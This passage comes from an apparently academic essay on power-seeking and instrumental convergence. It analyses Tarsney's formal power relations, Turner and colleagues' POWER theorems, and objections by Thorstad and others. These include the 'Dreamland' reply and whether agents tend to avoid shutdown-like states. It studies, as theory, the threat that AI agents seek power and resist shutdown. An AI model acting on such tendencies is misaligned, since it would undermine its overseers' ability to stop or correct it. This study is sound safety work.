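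Some commenters thought that the argument concerned only myopic agents, which look no further than the next result. Suppose two acts each produce ten paperclips, but one of them also turns the agent into a cake-maker. An agent that counts only those ten paperclips would be indifferent between the acts, while one that counts all the paperclips it will make in its lifetime would refuse to become a cake-maker. Southan replied that myopia is irrelevant and that the disagreement is about what it is to have a goal, which he defines as an end that an agent intends to bring about. One commenter doubted that an agent could have a goal without minding whether it was achieved, and Southan acknowledged that he needed to say more about this.

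The timing problem therefore shows that Gallow's result depends on assuming that agents judge all their options by their present desires. This assumption doesn't follow merely from the idea that rational agents take the means to their ends. The problem doesn't refute the result, which concerns agents that meet the assumption. The assumption matters for more than goal preservation. If an agent whose favourite outcome is C could rationally stop wanting C, it could then go left without failing at any goal it still had. An agent could likewise skip any step that prepares for a later choice by dropping the goal that the step serves.

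Southan says the paper has a "narrow target" and accepts that there may be other reasons to expect AI systems to preserve their goals. A commenter argues that people will probably build systems that care about things in roughly the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and that such systems would resist changes to what they care about. Southan finds this plausible, but points out that it is a claim about the agents people are likely to build. It might not hold for a superintelligence very unlike anything we know, which the original thesis was also supposed to cover.

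## Power as the range of outcomes within reach

If agents judge their later options by the goals they have now, an observer who doesn't know those goals can still ask what an agent could bring about from each position. Tarsney informally defines power as the ability to influence how probable different outcomes are, and an agent has more of it when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He defines "a wider range" precisely in four ways and works out how reliably random agents choose more power in each sense.

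### Lotteries as points in a triangle

When there are only three possible outcomes, X, Y and Z, we can draw every lottery as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents a lottery that is certain to give one outcome. The midpoint of the side between X and Y represents an even chance of X or Y, and the centre of the triangle represents a probability of 1/3 for each outcome.

An agent's available set is a region of this triangle. Each deterministic plan gives one point, and the agent can reach every point between these points by randomising between plans. The region is therefore a convex polygon, a line segment or a single point.

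An agent's utility function determines the direction in which expected utility increases. Lotteries with the same expected utility lie on parallel straight lines, and the agent chooses an available lottery as far across these lines in that direction as possible. An agent that values all outcomes equally has no such direction, and Tarsney's conditions assign probability zero to such agents.

With four outcomes, the figure is a tetrahedron. In the running example, the agent can reach only corner A if it goes left, but it can reach the whole opposite face, with corners B, C and D, if it goes right.

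Tarsney's four relations compare such regions:

| Relation | One position gives more power than another if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | its available set contains the other's and something more | strict |
| Interiority | its available set contains the other's with room to spare in every direction | absolute |
| Relabelled inclusion | inclusion holds after we exchange the names of some outcomes | weak |
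| Relabelled interiority | interiority holds after we exchange the names of some outcomes | strict |

As before, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one if the convergence is weak, more likely to if it is strict, and certain to if it is absolute.

### When one set contains another

Suppose going left leads to A, and going right leads to a free choice of A, B, C or D. The right-hand set contains the left-hand one, so inclusion ranks going right higher. Tarsney's first proposition is that inclusion is strictly convergent. The proof is short:

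1. Whatever an agent could do from the smaller set, it could also do from the larger one. So no agent does worse by choosing the larger set.
2. The larger set contains at least one lottery outside the smaller set. Because the smaller set has no dents, we can draw a straight line with that lottery on one side and the whole of the smaller set on the other.
3. An agent whose direction of travel is straight across this line, towards the extra lottery, prefers it to everything in the smaller set.
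4. Small changes to this agent's utilities don't reverse its preference. If the extra lottery is better by some margin, it stays better as long as each utility changes by less than half that margin.
5. These utility functions therefore fill a region with some volume, and Tarsney's conditions give every such region some probability. All the remaining agents either prefer the larger set too or are indifferent and toss a coin.

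If a share $s$ of agents strictly prefer the larger set, a random agent chooses it with probability $s + (1-s)/2$. In the example, three quarters of agents like something better than A, so the probability of going right is 7/8. The remaining quarter, whose favourite is A, gain nothing from the other options and go right only half the time.

The converse of the second step also holds. If the supposedly weaker position offers even one lottery that the other doesn't, some agents will prefer that position. So inclusion holds exactly when no agent, whatever its goals, would do better from the weaker position.

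Interiority guarantees that every agent gains. The interior of a region consists of the points that aren't on its edge, so from any of them we can move a little way in every direction without leaving the region. Tarsney's second proposition is that interiority is absolutely convergent, and the proof has three steps:

1. Take the agent's best lottery in the smaller set. It lies in the interior of the larger set, so a small move in any direction gives another lottery in the larger set.
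2. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it likes one outcome better than another. Move a little probability from the worse outcome to the better one.
3. The new lottery is still in the larger set, and it has higher expected utility than anything in the smaller set.

For example, suppose X, Y and Z will each happen with probability 1/3 unless the agent intervenes. In one position, it can move up to 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. In a better position, it can move up to 0.2. The available sets are two hexagons around the centre of the triangle, the smaller one inside the larger. An agent that values X at 1, Y at 0.5 and Z at 0 can get an expected utility of 0.6 in the first position and 0.7 in the second. For any agent, the better position adds 0.1 times the difference in utility between its best and worst outcomes.

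### Relabelling the outcomes

Inclusion and interiority can't compare the two sides of the running example, because going right gives up A. Tarsney suggests that an agent's power shouldn't depend on *which* outcomes it can bring about, at least if we want to predict its behaviour without knowing what it wants. So he lets us swap the names of outcomes before comparing the sets. If we swap A and B, going left leads to B, which is one of the options on the right. Relabelled inclusion therefore ranks going right above going left.

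None of the other three relations does so. In particular, relabelled interiority doesn't apply, because the face with corners B, C and D is flat and has no interior within the tetrahedron. The probability is 3/4 because each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite. Relabelled inclusion alone guarantees only 1/2.

It guarantees that much because we can pair each agent with a partner whose utilities for the renamed outcomes are swapped. Under Tarsney's conditions, the two partners are equally probable. If one prefers a set to its relabelled copy, the other prefers the copy. A random agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive to any agent.

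Tarsney gives an example to show that adding them may not attract anyone either. An agent can go up, which leads to one lottery, or down, which leads to a choice between two:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we exchange X and Y, the upper lottery becomes the first lower one. Going down also offers a second lottery, so relabelled inclusion ranks it higher. But Z has the same probability in every lottery, so an agent goes up if it prefers X and down if it prefers Y. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make going down more common. It only gives more to agents that would have gone down anyway. For instance, an agent that values Y at 1 and everything else at 0 gains 1/3 instead of 1/6 by going down.

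Tarsney's third proposition also needs a restriction that he doesn't state. He allows any relabelling of outcomes, including one that moves three names round in a circle. Suppose one lottery gives X, Y and Z the probabilities 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3, and another gives them 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Such a relabelling turns one lottery into the other, so by Tarsney's definition they are equally powerful. Now consider agents that value two outcomes at 1 and the other at 0. They prefer the lottery that makes the bad outcome less likely, which is the first if that outcome is Y or Z and the second if it is X. So a random agent of this kind chooses the first lottery with probability 2/3, and admissible distributions over goals can come as close to this case as we like.

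*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem in a related theory about Markov decision processes. It counts one set of options as containing a copy of another only if applying the relabelling twice restores the original names, which means that the relabelling swaps names in pairs. Pairing agents with partners, as in the argument above, works only for relabellings of this kind. With the same restriction, Tarsney's results about both relabelled relations hold.

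However, the relation is then not transitive. Exchanging X and Y in the first lottery gives a lottery with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, and exchanging Y and Z in that one gives the second lottery. Each exchange produces an equally powerful lottery, but no single exchange turns the first lottery into the second, so the relation doesn't compare them.

Tarsney's fourth proposition is that relabelled interiority is strictly but not absolutely convergent. His example against absolute convergence is a free choice between two certain outcomes, but the available set there is a line segment, which has no interior under his definition. A slightly different example makes his point. Suppose going left gives X, Y and Z the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Going right starts them at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and lets the agent move up to 0.1 of probability between any two outcomes. If we exchange X and Y, the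 left-hand lottery is in the middle of the right-hand region.

Every agent would rather go right than have this relabelled copy. At least half of all agents like the copy at least as much as the original, so they go right. Some agents slightly prefer the original to the copy but gain more from being able to move the probabilities, so they also go right, which takes the total above one half. If utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an agent goes right with probability 7/12, or about 58 per cent. An agent that values only X still goes left, because it gets 0.6 there and at most 0.3 on the right.

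### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney's definitions apply to some of the goals on Bostrom's list under certain idealising assumptions. A dead agent's available set contains only the lottery that the world produces without it. If a living agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing, its available set includes that lottery too. Survival then ranks above death because the living agent's set contains the dead agent's set and more, unless the living agent can't produce any other lottery.

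Usually the point lies in the interior of the living agent's set, because the agent could shift the outcome slightly in any direction. Then any agent that isn't indifferent to everything prefers to survive. The exceptions arise when the point lies on the edge. For example, if X is bound to happen once the agent is dead, an agent that likes X best gains nothing by surviving.

The idealisation is that doing nothing has the same effects as being dead. But other people may react to an agent just because it exists, and a sick person who does nothing may still use up savings that their family would otherwise inherit. We must also leave the agent's own survival out of the description of outcomes. Otherwise an idle agent can't bring about "the garden is in flower and the agent is dead" unless it can destroy itself. The agent must also have later choices to make, which the safe option in Gallow's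 game of Russian roulette doesn't provide.

The day-out example shows how free information enlarges the available set. Suppose both the beach and the museum will be open to the person in the morning, so the three outcomes are a dry beach, a wet beach and the museum. Someone who doesn't check the weather can choose the museum, the beach or a coin toss between them, so their available set is a line segment. Someone who checks can also go to the beach only if it is dry, or only if it is wet, and to the museum otherwise. Their available set is a parallelogram with the four plans that don't use a coin toss at its corners, and the line segment is one of its diagonals.

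So checking adds lotteries and, like any free information, removes none. It doesn't meet the stricter standard of interiority here, since the ends of the diagonal are corners of the parallelogram. Only agents that rank the museum between the two kinds of beach day gain from checking, because only their choice would depend on the weather. If no two outcomes have the same utility, these are a third of random agents. The other two thirds are indifferent and toss a coin to decide whether to check, so a random agent checks the weather with probability 2/3.

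This is closely related to Good's theorem, named after the statistician I. J. Good. The theorem is that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision, and raises it if there is some chance that the information will change which act is best. If the possible answers to a question are $E_1, E_2, \dots$ and $U(a \mid E_k)$ is the expected utility of act $a$ given answer $E_k$, then

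$$\sum_k P(E_k)\max_a U(a \mid E_k) \;\geq\; \max_a \sum_k P(E_k)\,U(a \mid E_k).$$

The agent chooses the best act for each answer on the left-hand side, but has to choose one act for all of them on the right. With the utilities given earlier, the left-hand side is 0.88 and the right-hand side is 0.7. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) credits the result to L. J. Savage (1954) as well as Good (1967), and extends it to evidence that changes an agent's probabilities without making anything certain, such as a glimpse of the sky through a dirty window.

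*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* examines the presuppositions of the proof and calls the theorem's conclusion false unless it is qualified. The theorem fails, for example, for the agent that gave up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing a prediction about its own later act. Tarsney's decision trees exclude such cases because they fix the probability of each chance event in advance.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking is rational only when it is a way to do this. The parallelogram fits their advice, because its two new corners are the plans that depend on the weather. A broken barometer wouldn't add them. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem doesn't hold for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who thinks the chance of rain is between 20 and 60 per cent and won't settle on a number.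 Tarsney's agents have precise probabilities, so this objection concerns how well his model describes real agents.

Getting the information must also take no time, close off no acts and provoke no reaction from anyone. Reading a rival's letters may violate all three conditions.

Resources fit less neatly than survival or information. Inclusion would hold if the agent could leave its resources unused and be no worse off than without them. This may be false if other people can see what it owns, since someone who inherits a fortune can attract lawsuits without spending any of it. Interiority would require the resources to help with every goal. In the example with two hexagons, electricity might let the agent move 0.2 of probability instead of 0.1. But an agent that can already make X certain can't use more electricity to make it more certain, just as Sharadin's million dollars doesn't make him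 more likely to get his stick of gum. The comparison also begins after the agent has acquired the resources, so it leaves out anything that the time spent acquiring them may have ruled out.

### Why no ranking covers every pair

The four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney's fifth proposition is that no complete ranking is convergent for every distribution of goals meeting his conditions. So no numerical measure of power can compare all positions and also predict, for every such distribution, which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose.

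The proof uses the same kind of choice as his four-outcome example, but is easiest to follow with three outcomes. In the first position, the agent can exclude any one outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. In the second, it can give any one outcome probability 3/5 and the other two 1/5 each.

| | Exclude one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent content with all but one outcome | 1 | 4/5 |
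| Agent content with only one outcome | 1/2 | 3/5 |

*Expected utility, if the agent values outcomes it is content with at 1 and the others at 0*

An agent that is content with all but one outcome can exclude the bad one in the first position and be sure of a good result. In the second position, it can raise the probability of a good outcome, but the bad one still has probability 1/5. An agent that is content with only one outcome does better in the second position, where it can give that outcome probability 3/5, compared with 1/2 in the first.

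A complete ranking must rank one position at least as high as the other. If it ranks the first at least as high, its prediction is wrong when nearly all agents are content with only one outcome, and if it ranks the second at least as high, its prediction is wrong when nearly all are content with all but one. As with four outcomes, distributions that meet all of Tarsney's conditions can come as close as we like to either case, so neither ranking is even weakly convergent. Ranking the positions equally also fails, because it would require agents to choose each position equally often.

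In the triangle, the first position appears as an upside-down triangle whose corners are the midpoints of the sides. The second appears as a smaller triangle the right way up. Neither of these triangles contains the other, and renaming the outcomes doesn't move either of them.

One natural measure of power that Tarsney considers is the highest probability an agent can give each event, averaged over all events. An event is a set of outcomes, such as "X or Y", and there are eight here, including the certain event and the impossible one. The first position (excluding) scores about 0.69 and the second (raising) 0.65. Averaging over only the three single outcomes reverses the ranking, with excluding at 0.5 and raising at 0.6.

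Any complete measure has to settle this kind of disagreement by assumption. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a measure of a person's power that combines their ability to achieve each possible goal into one number, and it states its assumptions as six axioms. One axiom, the "reliability preference", requires power to increase when a person becomes better at a goal they can already achieve fairly reliably and correspondingly worse at a less achievable one. Together, the axioms imply that an ability $x$ contributes $\alpha x^{\zeta}$, with $\alpha > 0$ and $\zeta > 1$. If $\zeta$ is 2, for example, someone who can achieve one goal with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 has more power than someone who can achieve each with probability 0.5. This may be a sensible way to decide what is worth protecting, but a random agent would not necessarily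 choose the position with the higher score.

Knowing more about the distribution of goals can settle particular comparisons. Suppose an agent's best outcome is worth 1, its worst 0 and the other $m$. Excluding the worst gives it $(1+m)/2$ and raising the probability of the best gives it $(3+m)/5$, so excluding is better if $m$ is above 1/3. If utilities are independent and uniform, then after rescaling $m$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so there is a 2/3 probability that the agent prefers excluding. Excluding is also at least as likely to be preferred as raising if every utility function is as probable as its mirror image, as Gallow's conditions imply. But Tarsney mentions disagreements that this symmetry wouldn't settle. Agents that find most outcomes middling want influence over the few extreme ones, while agents that find half the outcomes good and half bad mainly want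 to end up in the good half.

Even knowing the complete distribution might not give us a ranking. Take the earlier lotteries with probabilities (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) and (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), and add a third with (1/3, 1/2, 1/6). If agents are content with all but one outcome, they prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each with probability 2/3. No ranking can therefore predict the more likely choice in all three pairs. The same thing can happen in elections, when one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

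### What an incomplete ranking can predict

Few real choices satisfy inclusion or interiority. Running for office, for example, may rule out a quiet private life. Tarsney compares his results to Good's theorem, which is still instructive even though it assumes that information is free, which is almost never true.

Inclusion can fail to rank two options when one of them reaches some outcomes only after even a small detour. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, an online post, describes someone who can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career, with the option of attending college afterwards. If we consider only the final career, inclusion ranks trade school higher because it gives access to all three. But anyone who wants one of the college careers would rather not spend time at trade school first. If each career is equally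 likely to be the favourite, going straight to college is best two thirds of the time. If outcomes also include when the career starts, neither option's set of outcomes contains the other's, so inclusion doesn't rank them.

Inclusion is also fragile because it can depend on what indifferent agents do. Two thirds of the agents that could check the weather were indifferent to checking, and the probability of checking was 2/3 only because half of these indifferent agents checked. If checking involves even a trivial chance of missing the day out, which all the agents would dislike, the indifferent agents stop checking and the probability falls to just under 1/3. This tiny change in the available set halves the probability, although Tarsney says that the probability of choosing a position changes continuously as its available set changes. Interiority is more robust because no agents are indifferent,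 so a small drawback deters only those that stood to gain less than they would lose from it.

An incomplete ranking can still rule out some choices. Suppose an agent has ten possible first steps, and the available sets for six of them lie in the interior of the available set for a seventh. We can predict that the agent won't take any of those six, even if we can't rank the other four. Relabelled relations don't let us rule out a step in this way, because they compare only how often agents choose each of two positions. In the running example, relabelled inclusion ranks going left below going right, but a quarter of agents still go left.

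Statisticians have used a similar incomplete ranking since the 1950s. David Blackwell compared sources of information, such as weather forecasts, without assuming anything about the decisions they would inform. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states his result as an equivalence between three conditions: the second source is a noisy version of the first, the first makes available every strategy that the second does, and every decision-maker weakly prefers the first. For example, a forecast that is right 90 per cent of the time, whatever the weather, is better than one that is right 80 per cent of the time, because anyone with the first could imitate the second by reversing one report in eight at random.

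Blackwell's theorem can't rank every pair of forecasts. One forecast may catch all rain but give some false alarms, while another gives no false alarms but misses some rain. Someone drying hay might prefer the first and someone watering a garden the second. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes two responses: asking how useful a source is for one particular decision, or comparing only sources that rank in the same order for every decision. A third is to consider only certain families of decisions, which *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) reports has given some authors more complete rankings.

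An observer who knows something about an agent's goals can use that knowledge to rank positions. Tarsney concludes that a definition of power that ignores how agents come to have their goals will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. But the observer may not need to know much. If the observer knows that the agent's middle outcome is worth more than a third of the way from its worst to its best, that is enough to predict that the agent will exclude an outcome instead of raising the probability of one.

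## Power as average achievable value

Turner and colleagues measure a position's power by how well an agent could do from it, averaged over the goals the agent might have. This measure gives every position a number, so it can compare any two positions, including pairs that Tarsney's relations leave unranked. Tarsney's fifth proposition implies that no such number can always predict which of two positions a random agent will choose. Turner and colleagues prove a more limited result, that in environments with a certain kind of symmetry, one step leads to more power than another and is also best for most goals.

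### Building the measure

They start from the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and express it in a Markov decision process where the agent collects, at each moment, the reward of the state it is in. To fit the running example into this model, suppose an agent that reaches A, B, C or D stays there for ever. The second choice is also a state, and the agent collects its reward once on the way through. The rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9.

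The optimal value of a state, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, is the largest discounted total that an agent with reward function $R$ can collect from state $s$. In A, the agent collects the same reward at every moment, so the total is $R(A)(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 10R(A)$. At the second choice, the agent collects that state's reward once, then moves to whichever of B, C and D has the highest reward, which adds 9 times that reward to the discounted total. Averaging over reward functions gives 5 for A and 0.5 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.25 for the second choice.

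Turner and colleagues find two faults with this average. It includes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect, and it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, the averages are 50 and 74.75. So they subtract the present reward and rescale what is left:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

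| | A (after going left) | Second choice (after going right) |
|---|---|---|
| Average optimal value | 5 | 7.25 |
| Without the present reward | 4.5 | 6.75 |
| Multiplied by 0.1/0.9 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The last row would be the same with any other discount factor. POWER is, roughly, the average reward per step that an agent can get from the next step on.

With uniform rewards, a state where the agent can do nothing scores 0.5, not 0, because a random reward function is as likely to give that state a high reward as any other. The highest possible score with $n$ states is $n/(n+1)$, which a state reaches if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there.

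The starting point of the running example scores about 0.78 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the agent loses power whichever way it goes. It loses more when it settles on B, C or D, each of which scores 0.5. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. By this comparison, going right seeks power, even though the agent does so only to use that power one step later.

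More patient agents go right more often. In this version of the example, the probability of going right is $1/2 + \gamma/4$, which is 0.725 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 0.525 when it is 0.1. An impatient agent mainly compares the reward in A with the reward at the second choice itself, and each is equally likely to be higher.

A patient agent's power hardly changes until it does something it can't undo. If an agent can move between two states in one step each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its power in the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, walking into the next room changes an agent's power by at most 0.01 if it can walk straight back.

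The definition also assumes that the agent can find its best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win. They offer a variant that counts only the policies an agent would actually follow. Their example has five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by picking one particular action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 0.5. Once it has learned to reach the three easy states, it scores 0.75, and if it also learns to reach the other two, about 0.83. This fits Bostrom's claim about cognitive enhancement, since the agent gains power just by learning.

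### Copies and permutations

POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If an observer is certain that the agent values only state A, then A has the most POWER a state can have. To say that one state gives more power than another without relying on a particular distribution, Turner and colleagues compare what the agent can do from each.

We can describe each policy by how often it visits each state, discounting later visits. This list is called a discounted visit distribution. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going left gives 1 visit to the start and 9 discounted visits to A. Going right and choosing B gives 1 visit to the start, 0.9 to the second choice and 8.1 to B. With this $\gamma$, the entries for any policy add up to 10. To find a policy's value, we multiply each state's discounted visits by its reward and add the results.

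One set of lists contains a copy of another if we can swap the names of some states in pairs and turn every list in the second set into a list in the first. The running example narrowly fails this test, because the agent can reach A one step sooner than B. We can fix this by adding a one-step corridor on the left. Going left then gives 1 visit to the start, 0.9 to the corridor and 8.1 to A. If we swap the corridor with the second choice, and A with B, this list becomes the list for going right and choosing B.

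Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking a reward function, permuting its rewards among the states in every possible way, and counting the permutations that favour each side. The table shows these counts for an agent so patient that only the final outcome matters.

| Rewards to assign to A, B, C and D | Permutations favouring right | Favouring left | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 18 | 6 | 0 |
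| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Right is better for "most" reward functions if, whichever rewards we start with, at least as many permutations favour right as favour left. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most". The third row meets the definition even though three of its four permutations are ties, and the last row meets it even though no permutation favours right.

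The definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions, whose probabilities we can permute among the states in the same way. If a distribution already treats all states alike, permuting it changes nothing, so there is only one case to count. By the theorems, one option then has at least as much POWER as another, or is at least as likely to be best, for that distribution itself.

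### The theorems and why they hold

The first result is that states with more options have more power. If the visit distributions available from one state contain a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much POWER under most reward distributions, whatever the discount factor. The copy can leave out any option that is never the single best one, such as alternating for ever between two states when the agent could stay in the better of them.

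The result about actions needs more conditions. Suppose the visit distributions available after going right contain a copy of those available after going left. Turner and colleagues prove that:

- going right leads to at least as much POWER under most distributions, if an agent that goes left can never return to the start;
- going right is at least as likely to be optimal under most distributions, if the agent can reach the states on either side only by making the corresponding first move.

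If going right also offers an extra option that is the single best one for some reward function, then the tendency can't be equal in both directions for every distribution. The corridor example meets all these conditions.

The proof pairs agents with partners in the same way as Tarsney's relabelled relations. If A has a reward of 0.9, B 0.6, C 0.3 and D 0.1, a patient agent goes left, but its partner, with the rewards of A and B swapped, goes right. Every reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many reward functions favour right as favour left.

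Swapping A and B doesn't turn every reward function that favours right into one that favours left. If A has 0.3, B 0.6, C 0.9 and D 0.1, the agent goes right to reach C, and it still does so after the swap. These unpaired reward functions give right its majority. For a patient agent, we can also swap A with C or D, so each reward function that favours left has three different partners that favour right, and the majority is at least three to one.

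In 2021, Turner and colleagues left open whether having more such swaps always strengthens the tendency. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives lower bounds on the tendency's strength. The guaranteed proportion of cases in which the agent seeks power increases with the amount of power at stake.

The results compare only two options at a time. Most distributions may give a small room more POWER than a cupboard, and most may give a large room more than the small one. But these needn't be the same distributions, so it doesn't follow that most rank all three in that order.

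Exact copies are also rare outside simple models because, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, irregular chance events make the condition hard to meet. Suppose every path on the right has a one in a thousand chance of ending in some fifth outcome. Then none of them exactly matches the path on the left, and the theorem no longer applies. Yet with uniform rewards, a patient agent still goes right with probability 0.74975, so the symmetry is sufficient for the tendency but not necessary.

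### Shutdown as a state that nobody leaves

Turner and colleagues get a more widely applicable result for agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. This average depends only on the pattern the agent settles into, such as staying in one state or going round a loop. If one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another, the agent tends to end up in the larger set, provided that no other pattern worth considering passes through any of the states used by the two sets. The running example meets this condition without the corridor, since the length of the journey no longer matters.

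It follows that agents tend not to end up in any particular state where they could stay forever. A robot that could stop anywhere in a room will probably not stop for good in the centre, because for most reward functions some other spot is at least as good. It may still cross the centre on its way to another spot.

Designers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. The agent can't pass through such a state on its way elsewhere, so if it tends not to end up there, it tends not to go there at all. Suppose an agent can choose to stay in any one of 100 states, including shutdown, and the states' rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown is the best choice with probability 1/100. Its POWER is 0.5, compared with 0.99 for a state from which the agent can go straight to any of the other 99.

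Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, ignoring its usual scoring. In one position, going left means being caught by a ghost. For most ways of assigning rewards to states, an agent that maximises its average reward goes another way, although few of these reward functions resemble the real score. However, each "game over" screen in their model shows where everything was when Pac-Man died, so other ways of dying later are separate states and count among the options he keeps by staying alive. Most reward functions therefore favour not dying immediately, which is weaker than favouring survival.

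The tendency to keep options open can also make an agent careful. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent crossing a room with a vase in it would tend not to break the vase straight away, because it couldn't mend the vase afterwards. The theorem applies in the same way to breaking the vase and being shut down, since each closes off options.

### High average value, seldom chosen

Agents do not necessarily choose the position with more POWER most of the time. POWER averages how well agents can do from a position, so it depends on how much each agent gains, whereas the frequency of a choice depends only on which option each agent prefers.

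Suppose each outcome is worth 1 to an agent with probability 0.1 and otherwise worth 0. The agent can have a free choice between two outcomes or an even lottery over ten others. The free choice is worth 1 unless both outcomes are worthless, so its average value is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The lottery is worth 0.10 on average.

| | Free choice between two outcomes | Even lottery over ten others |
|---|---|---|
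| Average value | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Strictly better for | 19% of agents | about 53% of agents |

The remaining 28 per cent are indifferent. The lottery is better when both outcomes in the free choice are worthless and at least one of the ten in the lottery is not. This happens with probability 0.81 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 0.53. Agents that prefer the lottery gain about 0.15 on average, while those that prefer the free choice gain 0.9. If indifferent agents toss a coin, about two thirds of agents choose the option with the lower average value.

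This doesn't contradict the theorems, because neither option contains a copy of the other. An observer predicting behaviour should expect the lottery, though an agent like Kreps's diner, who will learn her tastes before choosing, should take the free choice.

Even without lotteries, the action that leads to more POWER can also fail to be optimal for most agents, when the position with more options is a detour for them, as trade school was for most people choosing a career. In a similar example from Turner and colleagues, with uniform rewards and a very patient agent, the position from which the agent can reach three final states has a POWER of 3/4, and the one from which it can reach only two of them has a POWER of 2/3. The action that leads to the higher-POWER position is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

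Turner and colleagues give this example to show that the definition of POWER doesn't by itself imply that optimal agents seek it. But the action that leads to more POWER is also the one chosen more often at a fork where the two branches lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The theorems don't show how many real decisions have this form, which is an empirical question.

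### Dreamland

One of Thorstad's objections to using these theorems in arguments about catastrophe concerns the assumption that shutdown is a single state. Designers could replace that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around freely but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and one of these theorems then implies that entering Dreamland is better for most reward functions.

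If we accept this conclusion, designers can easily remove the danger by providing a Dreamland. We could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see how alike the dreams are and value the whole network about as much as a single shutdown state. But Thorstad thinks this reply abandons the counting argument, since the only reason shutdown seemed unattractive was that it was one state among many.

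The appeal to similarity is still the better reply, and the defender concedes less by making it than Thorstad suggests. An agent that cares only about paperclips or whales gains no more from a hundred kinds of dream than from being switched off, because the outside world carries on without it either way. Such an agent still has reason to stay out if the outcomes outside differ in ways it cares about.

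Suppose patient agents choose where to stay from 100 dreams in Dreamland and three outcomes outside it, and their values for these are independent and uniform. If every agent cared about the differences between dreams, about 97 per cent would enter Dreamland. If only one in twenty cared and the rest valued all the dreams equally, about 29 per cent would enter. If there were only one dream, 25 per cent would enter.

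So Dreamland shows that the theorem alone can't establish that most agents would resist shutdown, though it doesn't show that most would accept being harmless. To conclude that most would resist, we also need to assume that agents care more about differences in the outside world than about differences inside the machine. This is plausible for agents that people build to act in the world, but it is a substantive assumption about their goals. The count over permutations doesn't make this assumption, because it treats all states as equally distinct.

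### What permutations say about a particular agent

Thorstad also objects that permutations are "motivationally inert", meaning that we can't use them to predict what an agent will do. If an agent values being shut down at 3, the best states in one room at 2 and the best states in another at 1, it prefers to shut down. It would prefer something else under most permutations of these numbers, but it acts on the values it has.

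In a longer version of the argument, Thorstad distinguishes two ways to read the theorems. On an internal reading, they describe how an agent reasons when it is unsure about its own rewards. But its expected reward already accounts for that uncertainty, so the permutations give it nothing further to consider. On an external reading, they mean that the designers or the training environment could easily have been different enough to produce an agent with permuted rewards. If true, this would tell us something about behaviour, but Thorstad says it needs an argument, because the number of bad alternatives doesn't show that any of them nearly came about, as in his example of the old lady crossing the street.

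Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that counting permutations weights them all equally, although some may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

This reply has some merit, though it needs support from outside the theorems. Designers can easily make an agent that accepts shutdown by giving shutdown the highest reward, but if the agent is patient, it will switch itself off at once, which makes it useless. They need an agent that works until someone tells it to stop and then stops, without trying to prevent or provoke the instruction. That is a much more specific requirement than a high reward for one outcome. The theorems show that designers can't expect to meet it by choosing rewards at random, but Thorstad is right that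 they don't show how likely designers are to fail when they try.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

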